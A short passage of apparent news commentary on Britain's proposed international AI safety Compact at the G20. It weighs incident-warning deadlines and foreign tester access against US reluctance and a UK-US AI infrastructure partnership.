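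American and Chinese signatures alone would prove little, since both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The Compact would be an advance if it required countries to warn each other of an incident within a set number of hours, and if it guaranteed foreign testers access that Washington could not withdraw at will. If the United States refuses these terms, Britain will have to choose between a weak text that everyone signs and a stronger one for a smaller group. Burnham calls his country an "honest broker", but he announced the G20 plan on the same day as an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. Choosing the stronger text would put that partnership at risk.
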